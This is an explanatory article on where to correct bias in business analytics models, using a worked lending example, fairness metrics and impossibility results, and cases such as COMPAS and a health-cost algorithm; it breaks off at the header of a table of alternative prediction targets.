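# Choosing where to correct bias in business analytics: problem formulation, data collection, the algorithm or its outputs

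## How an analytics project makes decisions, and the four points where bias can be corrected

Business analytics uses data and statistical models to run a company's operations, such as setting prices, screening job applicants, planning deliveries and deciding who gets a loan. Many of these models predict something about a person, and the firm then acts on the prediction. Such a system is biased when it systematically disadvantages one group of people. Most of the concern is about groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment.

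Firms can do this without meaning to. The American retailer Staples adjusted its online prices based on how close a customer lived to a competitor's shop. Low-income customers often lived further away, so they paid more. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) reviewed cases of this kind and named four points in a project at which a manager can act. A lending model illustrates them.

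### From a business goal to a decision

A lender wants loans that earn more in interest than they lose in defaults. An algorithm can't predict this goal directly, so someone has to choose a recorded outcome, called a label, to stand for it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in the textbook chapter *Classification* that even "default" is not a definite outcome, because defaults differ in how much of the debt the lender recovers and how long it waits. In the US Federal Reserve data they analyse, someone is classed as a bad risk after a payment 90 days late on any account, or after a new collection account or public record. A lender that used the amount of money lost instead would classify some of the same people differently.

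Next the lender gathers records of past borrowers, pairing what it knew about each one (income, debts, payment history, address) with what happened to the loan. An algorithm then searches for a formula f that turns these inputs, X, into a score, usually an estimated probability of repayment. It minimises the average error, E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], where Y is the recorded outcome and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction.

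To turn scores into decisions, the lender has to set a threshold, the score above which an applicant gets the loan. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. Lending to someone who repays with probability p is then profitable on average when p is greater than 6(1 − p), so the threshold is 6/7, or about 86%. The threshold would be lower if defaults cost less.

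### The four control points

De-Arteaga and colleagues' four control points match these steps. The lending examples below are illustrations.

| Step in the project | Control point | What the lender might change |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to predict | Problem formulation | Predict money lost instead of a late payment |
| Gather records | Data collection | Obtain rent histories for applicants with no credit history |
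| Fit the model | Algorithm modification | Limit group differences during training, or give existing records new weights |
| Turn scores into approvals | Post-processing | Move the threshold |

Their main claim is that the right point for correcting bias depends heavily on where the bias comes from. For instance, if the recorded outcome is wrong for one group, a constraint during training equalises the wrong thing. The claim comes from a literature review, not from an experiment comparing the four points, and they say only that a given correction "may be most effective" for a given source. They also expect that firms will often need several corrections at once.

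*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) divides the process more finely, into seven stages that start with whether a model is viable at all and end with how an organisation fits it into its work. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat viability as part of problem formulation, where one possible outcome is a decision not to build the system.

Most of the technical literature uses a different division, into pre-processing (change the training data), in-processing (change how the model is trained) and post-processing (change the trained model's outputs). *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorted 341 publications this way and found 123 on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing, with some counted more than once. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*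 (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) says the division is still popular because it ties a method to practical constraints such as retraining costs and access to data.

But all three stages begin after someone has chosen a problem and assembled a dataset. An engineer who receives a table of past loans and a column marked "default" can apply every pre-, in- and post-processing method without asking whether that column is the right thing to predict, or who is missing from the table. Black and colleagues found that most of the research effort has gone into statistical modelling, and little into problem formulation or deployment.

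The two schemes also classify reweighting differently. Reweighting gives some existing records more influence on the model than others. Under Hort and colleagues' division, it is pre-processing because it acts on the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss it with the mathematical methods, apart from data collection, and on the four-point scheme it belongs with algorithm modification because, unlike data collection, it adds no new information. For example, a lender with 600 records from one group and 400 from another can multiply the weight of the smaller group by 1.5 so that the two count equally, but it learns nothing new about any applicant.

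### Measuring a gap between groups

The lender needs to know how large the gap is before correcting anything, and it can measure the gap in several ways. In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants and knows which of them would repay a loan, which no real lender could know.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay | 400 | 200 |
| Approved | 360 | 160 |
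| Approved and would repay | 320 | 140 |
| Approved and would default | 40 | 20 |
| Base rate (would repay ÷ applicants) | 66.7% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate (share of repayers approved) | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate (share of defaulters approved) | 20% | 10% |
| Precision (share of approved who repay) | 88.9% | 87.5% |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates. Here the rates are 60% and 40%, a ratio of 0.67. The four-fifths rule, a convention from US employment law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that fairness researchers now use the rule well outside employment. To reach 0.8, this lender would have to approve 192 people in group B instead of 160. Statistical parity is practical because anyone can check it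 without knowing who would have repaid. Its weakness is that it ignores repayment, so a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.

Equal opportunity requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. The lender approves 80% of them in group A and 70% in group B. If the lender had approved 80% in group B too, 20 more people who would repay would have received loans.

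Equalized odds adds a second condition, equal false positive rates. The lender fails this too: someone who would default is twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. Both kinds of error therefore favour A. (In much of the credit literature "positive" means default, which swaps the two error rates. Here it always means the favourable outcome.)

Predictive parity instead looks at the people approved, and requires that the same share in each group repay. The lender comes close, at 88.9% and 87.5%, and the remaining difference may be due to chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns against reading group gaps as exact figures, because small groups make them noisy. With 360 and 160 approvals, the standard error on this gap of 1.4 percentage points is about 3 points. The ten-point gap in true positive rates is more than two and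 a half times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

There are other definitions of fairness besides these four. Individual fairness, for example, requires that similar people receive similar decisions, so somebody has to define "similar". Firms and regulators mostly use group measures because these can be calculated from counts alone, but counts cannot show what caused a gap. Barocas and colleagues stress that the same gap in approvals could come from a spiteful loan officer or from social inequality that existed before anyone applied.

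### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The lender might try to correct its table one row at a time. Suppose it gives group B the same error rates as group A, approving 80% of B's repayers (160 people) and 20% of its defaulters (40 people). Equalized odds now holds, but B's approval rate is only 50% and its precision has dropped to 80%.

If it aims instead for equal precision and equal true positive rates, it approves 160 repayers and 20 defaulters in B. Precision is 88.9% in both groups, but the false positive rates are still 20% and 10%.

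Matching A's approval rate would require 240 approvals in B, where only 200 people would repay. Even a lender who could predict repayment perfectly would have to approve 40 people who would default, so precision in B could not exceed 83.3%.

The obstacle each time is the base rate, the share of each group that would repay. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for precision. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, their approval rates differ by

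(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR),

which for the first repair is (0.667 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.2), or ten percentage points. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and in the latter case the decision has nothing to do with repayment. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an example of that degenerate case. Their invented bank has base rates of 33% and 10% and satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but only because it selects 30% of everybody, good risks and bad alike.

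A second identity governs precision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

For group A this gives 2 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 1 × 0.143 × 0.7 = 0.10, as in the table. If precision and the true positive rate were the same in both groups, only p / (1 − p) would differ. It is 2 in group A and 1 in group B, so A's false positive rate would have to be double B's.

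Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ that much, an imperfect tool that meets Northpointe's criterion cannot also meet ProPublica's. Researchers studying educational and employment tests had found the same kind of conflict in the 1960s and 1970s.

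Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this result for scores. They considered three conditions: a score of 70% means a 70% chance of the outcome in each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in each group, and people without it do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Accepting approximate equality does not help much, because all three can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Even perfect prediction would not guarantee statistical parity, since a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 66.7% of group A and 50% of group B.

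Statistical parity and predictive parity can coexist for a yes-or-no decision if the lender checks predictive parity only among the people it approves. It could approve 240 people in group A, 210 of them repayers, and match B's 40% approval rate and 87.5% precision exactly. But 53% of the people it refused in A would have repaid, against 25% in B, and A's true positive rate would fall to 52.5%. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, rule this pairing out by requiring that a score mean the same thing in both groups at every level. Under that stricter requirement, any two of the three families of criteria (equal selection, equal errors, equal meaning of scores) conflict when base rates differ, unless the score is perfect or useless. They also prove that for any finite checklist of criteria, some further criterion fails as long as the two groups' data differ at all, even with equal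 base rates.

Base rates can change, though, because people respond to incentives. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models this response. If a decision-maker can change the rewards enough to make the groups' behaviour equal, equal error rates and predictive parity become compatible. However, when complying is systematically harder or more expensive for one group, the stakes have to differ between groups. A lender can also change the measured base rates by recording a different outcome. Counting money lost instead of late payments could widen or narrow the gap between 66.7% and 50%. The theorems take the outcome as given, but a firm chooses it during problem formulation.

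### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough, and not always needed

De-Arteaga and colleagues write that removing race, sex or age from the inputs is "neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent disparate outcomes".

Deleting group membership is insufficient because other inputs can stand in for it. Suppose the lender knows only whether an applicant lives in the north or the south of the city. The north has 480 members of A and 80 of B, and the south has 120 of A and 320 of B. Within each group, people in both districts repay at the same rate. Recorded repayment will still be 64% in the north and 55% in the south, solely because the districts have different mixes of A and B. A lender with a threshold of 60% will approve everyone in the north and refuse everyone in the south, thereby approving 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The ratio of these approval rates is 0.25, far worse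 than the 0.67 in the table.

Amazon had a similar problem when it chose areas for free same-day delivery partly by the number of Prime members in each postcode. The company said it had used no data on race, but the service left out predominantly black neighbourhoods, including some surrounded by areas that received it.

Removing the postcode as well may not help. Barocas and colleagues show that many inputs, each only faintly related to group membership, can together identify it accurately. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an exact condition, based on how accurately each person's group can be guessed from the remaining inputs. Accuracy is measured by the average of the two groups' error rates, which is 50% for random guessing. Some rule built on those inputs can breach the four-fifths ratio if and only if the best guess has an average error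 of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the rule approves. For the lender in the table, β is 0.4, so the limit is 45%. Guessing "A" for everyone the lender approved and "B" for everyone it refused is wrong for 40% of each group, which is already below the limit. A lender can run this kind of test on its inputs before it fits any lending model.

Deleting the attribute can also be unnecessary, and sometimes it does harm. For example, postcode may be a fair guide to repayment in group A, whose members live where they can afford to, but a poor one in group B, whose members were confined to a few districts by past discrimination, whatever their means. A model can give postcode less weight for group B only if it has access to group membership. Otherwise it has to apply one compromise to everybody. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of graduates who are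 the first in their family to attend university. They may leave with lower grades than classmates of equal ability, and a hiring model can allow for that only if its data identify them. But the model could also use this information to mark all such graduates down, so keeping the attribute does not guard against bias either.

Whether or not the model uses group membership, the lender needs it to check the results, and can't fill in the two columns of the table without it. The law limits when a model may use the attribute, and in lending those limits rule out some corrections that would otherwise work.

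## Where bias enters and how to tell one source from another

The hypothetical lender approved 80% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 70% of those in group B. It may have too few records of people in B, it may label B's borrowers as defaulters too readily, or its loan officers may overrule the model more often in A's favour. The lender's counts are consistent with all three explanations, but each calls for a different correction.

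### Six places where a gap can begin

De-Arteaga and colleagues list six sources of bias. One is sampling bias, a problem with who is in the data. Marketing departments often tune a campaign on customers in one region or on one postal route and then run it everywhere, so it may not suit people elsewhere. Sales forecasts based on social media similarly leave out customers who don't post.

Differential subgroup validity is a problem with what the data contain about each person. A health-management company that asks about a "red rash" learns much less about people with dark skin than about people with light skin, so it will miss more illness among people with dark skin. An input can also become less useful once people know it matters. When a test score decides admission, applicants who can afford tutoring and retakes raise their scores, and the same score no longer means the same thing for everyone.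 A lender could exploit differential validity deliberately by scoring applicants on their neighbourhood and ignoring their individual credit histories.

If the recorded outcomes are biased, a model can predict them accurately and still be predicting the wrong thing. Sometimes the outcome is a poor proxy, as when an American health programme used cost to stand for need, and sometimes it is a human judgement. If managers gave women lower reviews for the same work, a hiring model trained on those reviews will accurately predict lower reviews for women.

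The training objective can cause a gap too, because it usually rewards average performance. Suppose 90% of a shop's customers belong to group A and the rest to group B. One formula is wrong for 5% of A and 30% of B, and another is wrong for 8% of A and 10% of B. Their overall error rates are 7.5% and 8.2%, so the algorithm picks the first, which is much worse for B. This can happen even if the data represent both groups in their true proportions. It is more likely when engineers keep the formula simple to stop it from memorising the training data, since a simple formula may not be able to fit a different pattern for each group.

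Some tasks rest on a prejudiced assumption. Vendors sell software that they claim can infer a job applicant's personality from their face, an idea that De-Arteaga and colleagues trace to physiognomy, a discredited theory once used to justify racism. The software's scores can only reflect appearance, which differs by race, sex and age. Gender recognition for marketing assumes that a face reveals a customer's gender, so errors about transgender customers are built into the task.

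Finally, staff may apply the model's output differently to different groups. If loan officers overturn 20% of the model's refusals in group A and 5% in group B, approval rates will diverge even if the scores are unbiased.

### Matching the correction to the source

De-Arteaga and colleagues' recommendations for each source are as follows.

| Source of bias | Correction that may work best | What else may help | Warning |
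|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Data collection | Fairness constraints or post-processing, if the data hold enough information about the under-sampled group | Collect new data ethically and with informed consent |
| Differential subgroup validity | Algorithm modification, so that the model can fit each group's pattern | | Using different patterns for different groups may conflict with some regulation |
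| Biased recorded outcomes | Problem formulation | Data collection, if a less biased outcome can be obtained | Fairness constraints and post-processing may fail and mislead, because most of them treat the recorded outcome as true |
| Objectives that reward average performance | Algorithm modification | | Over-reliance on the chosen performance measure can hide the problem |
| Prejudiced assumptions in the task | Problem formulation | | The only answer may be to restructure the project or abandon it |
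| Uneven use by staff | Algorithm modification, if it helps staff and model complement each other | Monitoring after launch | Assess the staff and the model together |

These matches are the authors' reasoned judgement, not test results.

A firm can apply post-processing without access to the inside of the model, as Baumann (2025) points out in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, but it is not the first choice for any source of bias. Part of the reason is that recorded outcomes can be wrong. Equalising approval rates among recorded repayers does not help repayers whom the records list as defaulters.

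The recommendation for differential subgroup validity seems too simple. If postcode predicts repayment in both groups but in different ways, a more flexible model can use the difference. But if none of the lender's inputs reveals much about repayment in group B, changing the algorithm won't supply the missing information. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their review that, without new data, the only way to equalise performance may be to make predictions worse for the majority. In that situation the lender needs to collect new inputs.

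### Why guessing the cause is not enough

A manager can use the table only after finding the source of the bias. Black and colleagues studied how well people with technical training do this unaided. Their participants were 37 students on a graduate course who had all taken at least one earlier class in machine learning. The students heard a 45-minute lecture, with examples, on how choices at each stage of a project can cause harm. They then formed small teams, chose a field such as lending or child welfare, and had 30 minutes to discuss what exactly the model predicts, what harm it does, which choices might have caused the harm, and what might remedy it.

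Many had trouble with the first question. The finance team wanted to predict "creditworthiness", which is not a defined outcome. Some members of the organ transplant team described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, while others described it as predicting who would. The housing team named price differences as the harm but didn't identify whom they harmed.

The teams had even more trouble identifying causes and remedies. The child welfare team attributed harm to Black families to the tool's use of only three racial categories (White, Black and Other), which could not plausibly have caused it. The team proposed choosing training cases at random. Several teams blamed "biased data" and asked for "more comprehensive data collection". Black and colleagues consider these answers correct but too vague to act on.

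This was one class with half an hour to think, so it can't show how often professionals make the same mistakes. But Black and colleagues say the results fit their experience of working with practitioners. A firm can use several tests, each of which can detect some sources of bias and not others.

### Comparing the records with the population

The simplest test compares the people in the data with the people the firm serves, which can reveal sampling bias. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, did this for Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff use a commercial platform to find candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. The shares of women were fairly close, at 51.5% of registered candidates and 47.6% of the local labour force. People aged 55 and over made up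 15.6% of the labour force, but none appeared at any stage.

The comparison could not show why they were missing. They might never have registered, searches or employers' requirements might have excluded them, or someone might have removed them while cleaning the dataset.

A headcount can also miss the more damaging kind of sampling bias. Suppose the lender's records should contain 400 people from group B, 200 of whom repay. If half of the 400 are missing at random, the remaining 200 still repay at a rate of 50%, and the lender can learn the right pattern, though less precisely. If instead only 100 repayers are missing, the records hold more people from B (300), but their repayment rate is only 33%, so the model will be worse.

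According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025), an ideal model that uses group membership carries over to the full population if inclusion in the data depended only on people's group or only on their inputs. It may not carry over if inclusion depended on the outcome. Nobody can tell from the records alone which of these happened, so someone has to find out how people came to be in them.

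A shortage of records also does not prove that sampling caused the gap. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found that even removing a disadvantaged group from the training data often barely changed the gap in true positive rates.

### Adding records and watching the errors

To find out whether more data would help, the lender can train the model on 1,000 records, then 2,000, and so on, and plot each group's error on people it has held back for testing. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain how to read the result. They split a group's expected error into three parts:

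error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Bias here has its statistical meaning, error that remains because the model is too rigid to fit the group. Variance is error that depends on which records happened to be in the training set. (For yes-or-no predictions the noise and variance terms carry weights, since an unstable model is sometimes right by accident.) The gap between two groups is then

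gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|.

More records reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new inputs reduce noise. If noise differs between the groups, equalising their expected errors requires either new information or deliberately worse predictions for at least one group. Differences in variance, bias and noise can also cancel out, so a small gap in error doesn't prove that the model predicts well for both groups.

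The curves help to separate these parts. Chen and colleagues assume that, once the training set is large enough, a group's error follows

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of records, α and β describe how quickly the error falls, and δ is the level at which it flattens out. A gap that shrinks as n grows comes from variance, and sampling bias is a likely cause. A gap in δ comes from noise or from a model that is too rigid, and more records of the same kind won't close it.

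One study used 32,561 US census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training records cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. With the full training set, the model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, a gap of six percentage points. Curves fitted to the results predicted that this gap would be about four points with unlimited data. The gap in false positive rates was about eight points, and the curves predicted that it would stay there. More records of the same kind would therefore narrow the gap in false negatives but do almost nothing about the gap in false positives.

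Dividing δ between noise and bias is harder. One method put the noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, which suggests that these inputs predict men's incomes less accurately than women's. But these estimates depend on assumptions about the data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that noise and bias are defined relative to the best possible classifier, which is rarely available. A firm can partly avoid this problem by comparing two models on the same inputs. The noise is the same for both, so if a more flexible model narrows the gap in δ, the less flexible one was too rigid.

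If noise seems to be the problem, the next step is to find out whom it affects. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, Chen and colleagues' model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed categories of managerial job might help. Blau and Fariha (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, automate this kind of search with a system that finds the parts of a dataset where a disparity is largest and looks for factors that help cause it.

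None of this can detect bias in the recorded outcome, which Chen and colleagues leave outside the scope of their work. They measure error against that outcome, so if the records are unfair to women in both the training and the test data, the curves may show no sign of the problem.

### Checking scores against a second outcome

To detect bias in a recorded outcome, a firm usually needs another measure of what it cares about. Suppose the lender trained its model on late payments and later finds out how much money it lost on each loan. It can then compare groups A and B among borrowers with similar scores. If equal shares of A and B paid late, but the lender lost an average of $300 per loan in A and $150 in B, a late payment goes with a smaller loss in group B. A model trained on late payments will then overstate the cost of lending to B. Black and colleagues recommend testing a proposed target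 against related outcomes, and note that such a test exposed the problem with the health-cost algorithm.

The test works only if the second outcome is a better measure than the first, and the second may have its own faults. The amount lost, for instance, depends partly on how hard the lender pursued each debtor. The test also covers only people who received loans, so it can't detect bias caused by leaving everyone else out of the data.

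Without a more reliable measure of the outcome, a firm can misjudge even the size of its bias problem. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examined a model that outlines tumours in medical images. The performance gap between younger and older patients was 0.056 when measured against flawed labels and 0.040 when measured against more reliable ones, so the flawed labels inflated the gap by 40%.

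Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign for firms that have no second outcome. Their measure compares how often a model ranks someone with a good recorded outcome above someone with a bad one, within each group and across groups. If the records wrongly mark some of B's repayers as defaulters, the model will be less able to distinguish B's repayers from its defaulters. When the researchers deliberately changed labels, the measure rose on nearly all their datasets, although it barely moved on the COMPAS data. But the same sign would appear if the lender's inputs were less informative about B. The researchers concede that it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data from accurate data in which the groups really differ, and they offer no threshold for when the measure is too high. A high value is therefore a reason to look for a second outcome, but the measure can't replace one.

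A biased outcome in the training data may explain only part of a model's bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) works through an example in which the recorded outcome favours men. The model's total bias is the bias it would have had with a correct outcome, plus an amount that depends on how much the records favour men and how well the inputs reveal an applicant's gender. If the inputs revealed nothing about gender, the error in the records would add nothing to the total. A model trained on a perfectly fair outcome can still be biased, because correcting the records removes only the added amount.

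### Fitting separate models for each group

To test for differential subgroup validity, the lender fits one model to everyone, then either adds group membership as an input or fits a separate model for each group. If predictions for B improve, the inputs relate to repayment differently in B, or the shared model was too simple to fit both groups.

Pfohl and colleagues ran this comparison on US census data, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs. Predictions of who had public health insurance improved for nearly every group. Predictions of who earned over $50,000 improved less, so there was less evidence that the relationship between the other inputs and income differed by group.

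A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary work that separate models had higher error rates for both groups, because each model was trained on fewer records. The test also fails when the other inputs identify a person's group almost perfectly, since a sufficiently flexible shared model will then behave like separate ones.

An improvement can also mislead. If late payments are recorded more harshly for B than for A, a separate model for B will reproduce that bias and score better against the same records. A manager who saw only the improvement might conclude that B needed its own model, and would entrench the bias by adopting one. It is therefore safer to check the recorded outcome for bias first.

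Before fitting separate models, an analyst can also check whether the groups differ only in their mix of people. Suppose the model is wrong for 20% of applicants with short credit histories and 5% of those with long ones, whichever group they belong to. If 20% of A and 60% of B have short histories, the error rates are 8% and 14%. Pfohl and colleagues' test gives more weight to some applicants so that the whole population has B's mix of inputs. Here the population's error also becomes 14%, so the mix explains the entire gap. A separate model for B wouldn't help, but better information about people with short histories might. However, a badly fitted model can also pass this test.

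*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models that perform worse in a new setting. It separates the effect of a change in people's inputs from the effect of a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome, then looks for subgroups for which either change has made the model much worse. The user has to decide in advance how large a subgroup and how large a change are worth finding.

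### Following people through the process

All these tests can miss two sources of bias. One is a prejudiced assumption, such as the belief that faces reveal character. If the people who labelled the training photographs shared this belief, software that rates character from faces could agree with them equally well for every group, so someone has to question the task itself. The other is uneven use by staff, which happens after the model produces its output. To detect it, the firm has to compare the groups before and after each human decision.

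Galdón-Clavell's audit found gaps in shortlisting that the overall hiring figures did not reveal. Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76, which is below the four-fifths mark. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

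That drop occurred after matching, so it can't be explained by who chose to register. It doesn't prove that staff treated women unfairly, because the data contained no qualifications or work experience. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the staff. The agency kept no record of which keywords its staff searched for or why they left people out, and the vendor did not disclose how its platform ranked candidates. Baumann notes that real datasets often contain several biases at once, which are hard to separate even with good records. To tell the sources apart, Barcelona Activa would have to start by logging its searches and shortlisting decisions.

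## Changing what the model is asked to predict

An employer has to decide what to look for in a candidate before anyone builds a model. Better logs would not help with that decision, though they would help Barcelona Activa find the point at which a group of candidates drops out.

### From a goal to a decision rule

Suppose an employer wants a model that finds good employees. The employer first has to define "good", perhaps as job performance. Performance is what social scientists call a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, so the employer needs a recorded outcome to stand in for it, such as the ratings that managers gave past staff. Finally, the employer needs a decision rule, such as interviewing every applicant with a predicted rating of at least 4 out of 5.

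Any of these steps can create a gap between groups. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer that wants personable sales staff, finds "personable" hard to measure and uses sales figures instead. If the firm has usually given its best territories to men, its measure of a good salesperson partly reflects who had a good territory. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a label, such as punctuality, that may count against people who live far from work. If people with an immigrant background tend to be poorer and live further out, this label puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better in other respects.

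The step from construct to recorded outcome brings in measurement error. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem a proxy-construct mismatch, as when a hospital uses readmissions to stand for quality of care. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, write a measurement as

recorded value = true value + error.

The error tends to cancel out over many records if it averages zero in every group, but often it doesn't. On dating websites, for example, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Suppose managers rate men correctly on average and women 0.3 points too low. A woman then has to perform at 4.3 to get the rating a man gets for performing at 4. A model trained on the ratings can learn this error, and neither more records nor a test on held-back ratings will reveal it.

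Even mild errors of this kind can do a lot of damage. When Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of a disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones in the training data, the resulting model treated the group worse than a model trained without any data on that group.

The decision rule can also add a gap between groups. Suppose equal shares of men and women would earn a 4, but the application form reveals less about how women will perform. Predictions for women will then bunch around the average, say 3.5, and few will reach a threshold of 4. A threshold of 3.4 might favor women instead.

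Someone also has to choose whom to score. Black and colleagues give the example of a school system that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate, and could score them in 7th, 9th or 11th grade. By 11th grade, some of the pupils it most needed to find may have left school.

### Testing a proxy before relying on it

Jacobs and Wallach borrow their tests from psychology, education and political science. One is reliability, which means a measurement shouldn't change if the construct hasn't. Many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the score was probably measuring something other than his teaching.

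Other tests check validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is meant to. The lender's comparison of late payments with losses was one. Agreement between two measures is evidence of validity only if they don't share a fault. The COMPAS tool counts a new arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that does the same, even though police arrest some innocent people and miss some crimes.

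A measurement should also not track things it isn't meant to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this requirement into a statistical test. The analyst lists acceptable outcomes, such as grades and later employment for a university applicant, and one forbidden outcome, such as race. The analyst then adjusts the model's scores separately to fit each outcome and compares the average prediction errors. The model passes only if there is good evidence that it predicts the forbidden outcome less accurately than every acceptable one.

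In Coston's admissions example, the model passed the test for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive, since the test can miss a real difference. But Coston argues that developers should then reconsider how they formulated the problem, and that they may find the task doesn't suit prediction at all. A fairness constraint would not address whether the task suits prediction.

### How one firm arrived at its target

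Few firms choose a target this deliberately. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* describes a project that one author followed while working for six months as a data scientist at a large American company. The project was at a subsidiary that the paper calls CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold them to dealers as "leads". It wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying.

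The teams first agreed that a good lead was one that a particular dealer would finance. To predict that, they needed dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them, so the teams turned to credit scores. Under US law, CarCorp couldn't get exact scores without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about 10% of its leads. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so the teams redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

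Passi and Barocas point out that the two formulations treat people differently. If CarCorp matched leads to dealers, nearly everyone would have some chance of reaching a dealer, but the matches would repeat any prejudices the dealers already had. If it sorted leads by whether their credit scores were above or below 500, it might push dealers to consider people they had overlooked, but people below 500 might never reach a dealer. Which formulation is fairer depends on whether one cares more about access to loans or about existing bias among dealers.

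Nobody on the project explicitly debated this. Missing data and the price of outside data decided the matter. Many leads fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cut-off, and the models could separate them barely better than chance. The firm eventually halted the project. This is only one case, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

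The best-documented case of a bad target is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained one algorithm's objective, along with the inputs, scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

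The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race. Yet at the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26.3% more active chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

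The algorithm predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so using predicted cost to measure need understated Black patients' need relative to white patients'. The researchers attribute the lower costs to poorer access to care and to problems in how the health system treats Black patients, including lower trust.

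The researchers simulated closing the gap by replacing the healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No model achieved this figure; the simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model can only estimate.

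The researchers also trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label each model predicted, and tested them on the rest. Each row below describes the patients whom one model ranked in the top 3% for risk.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
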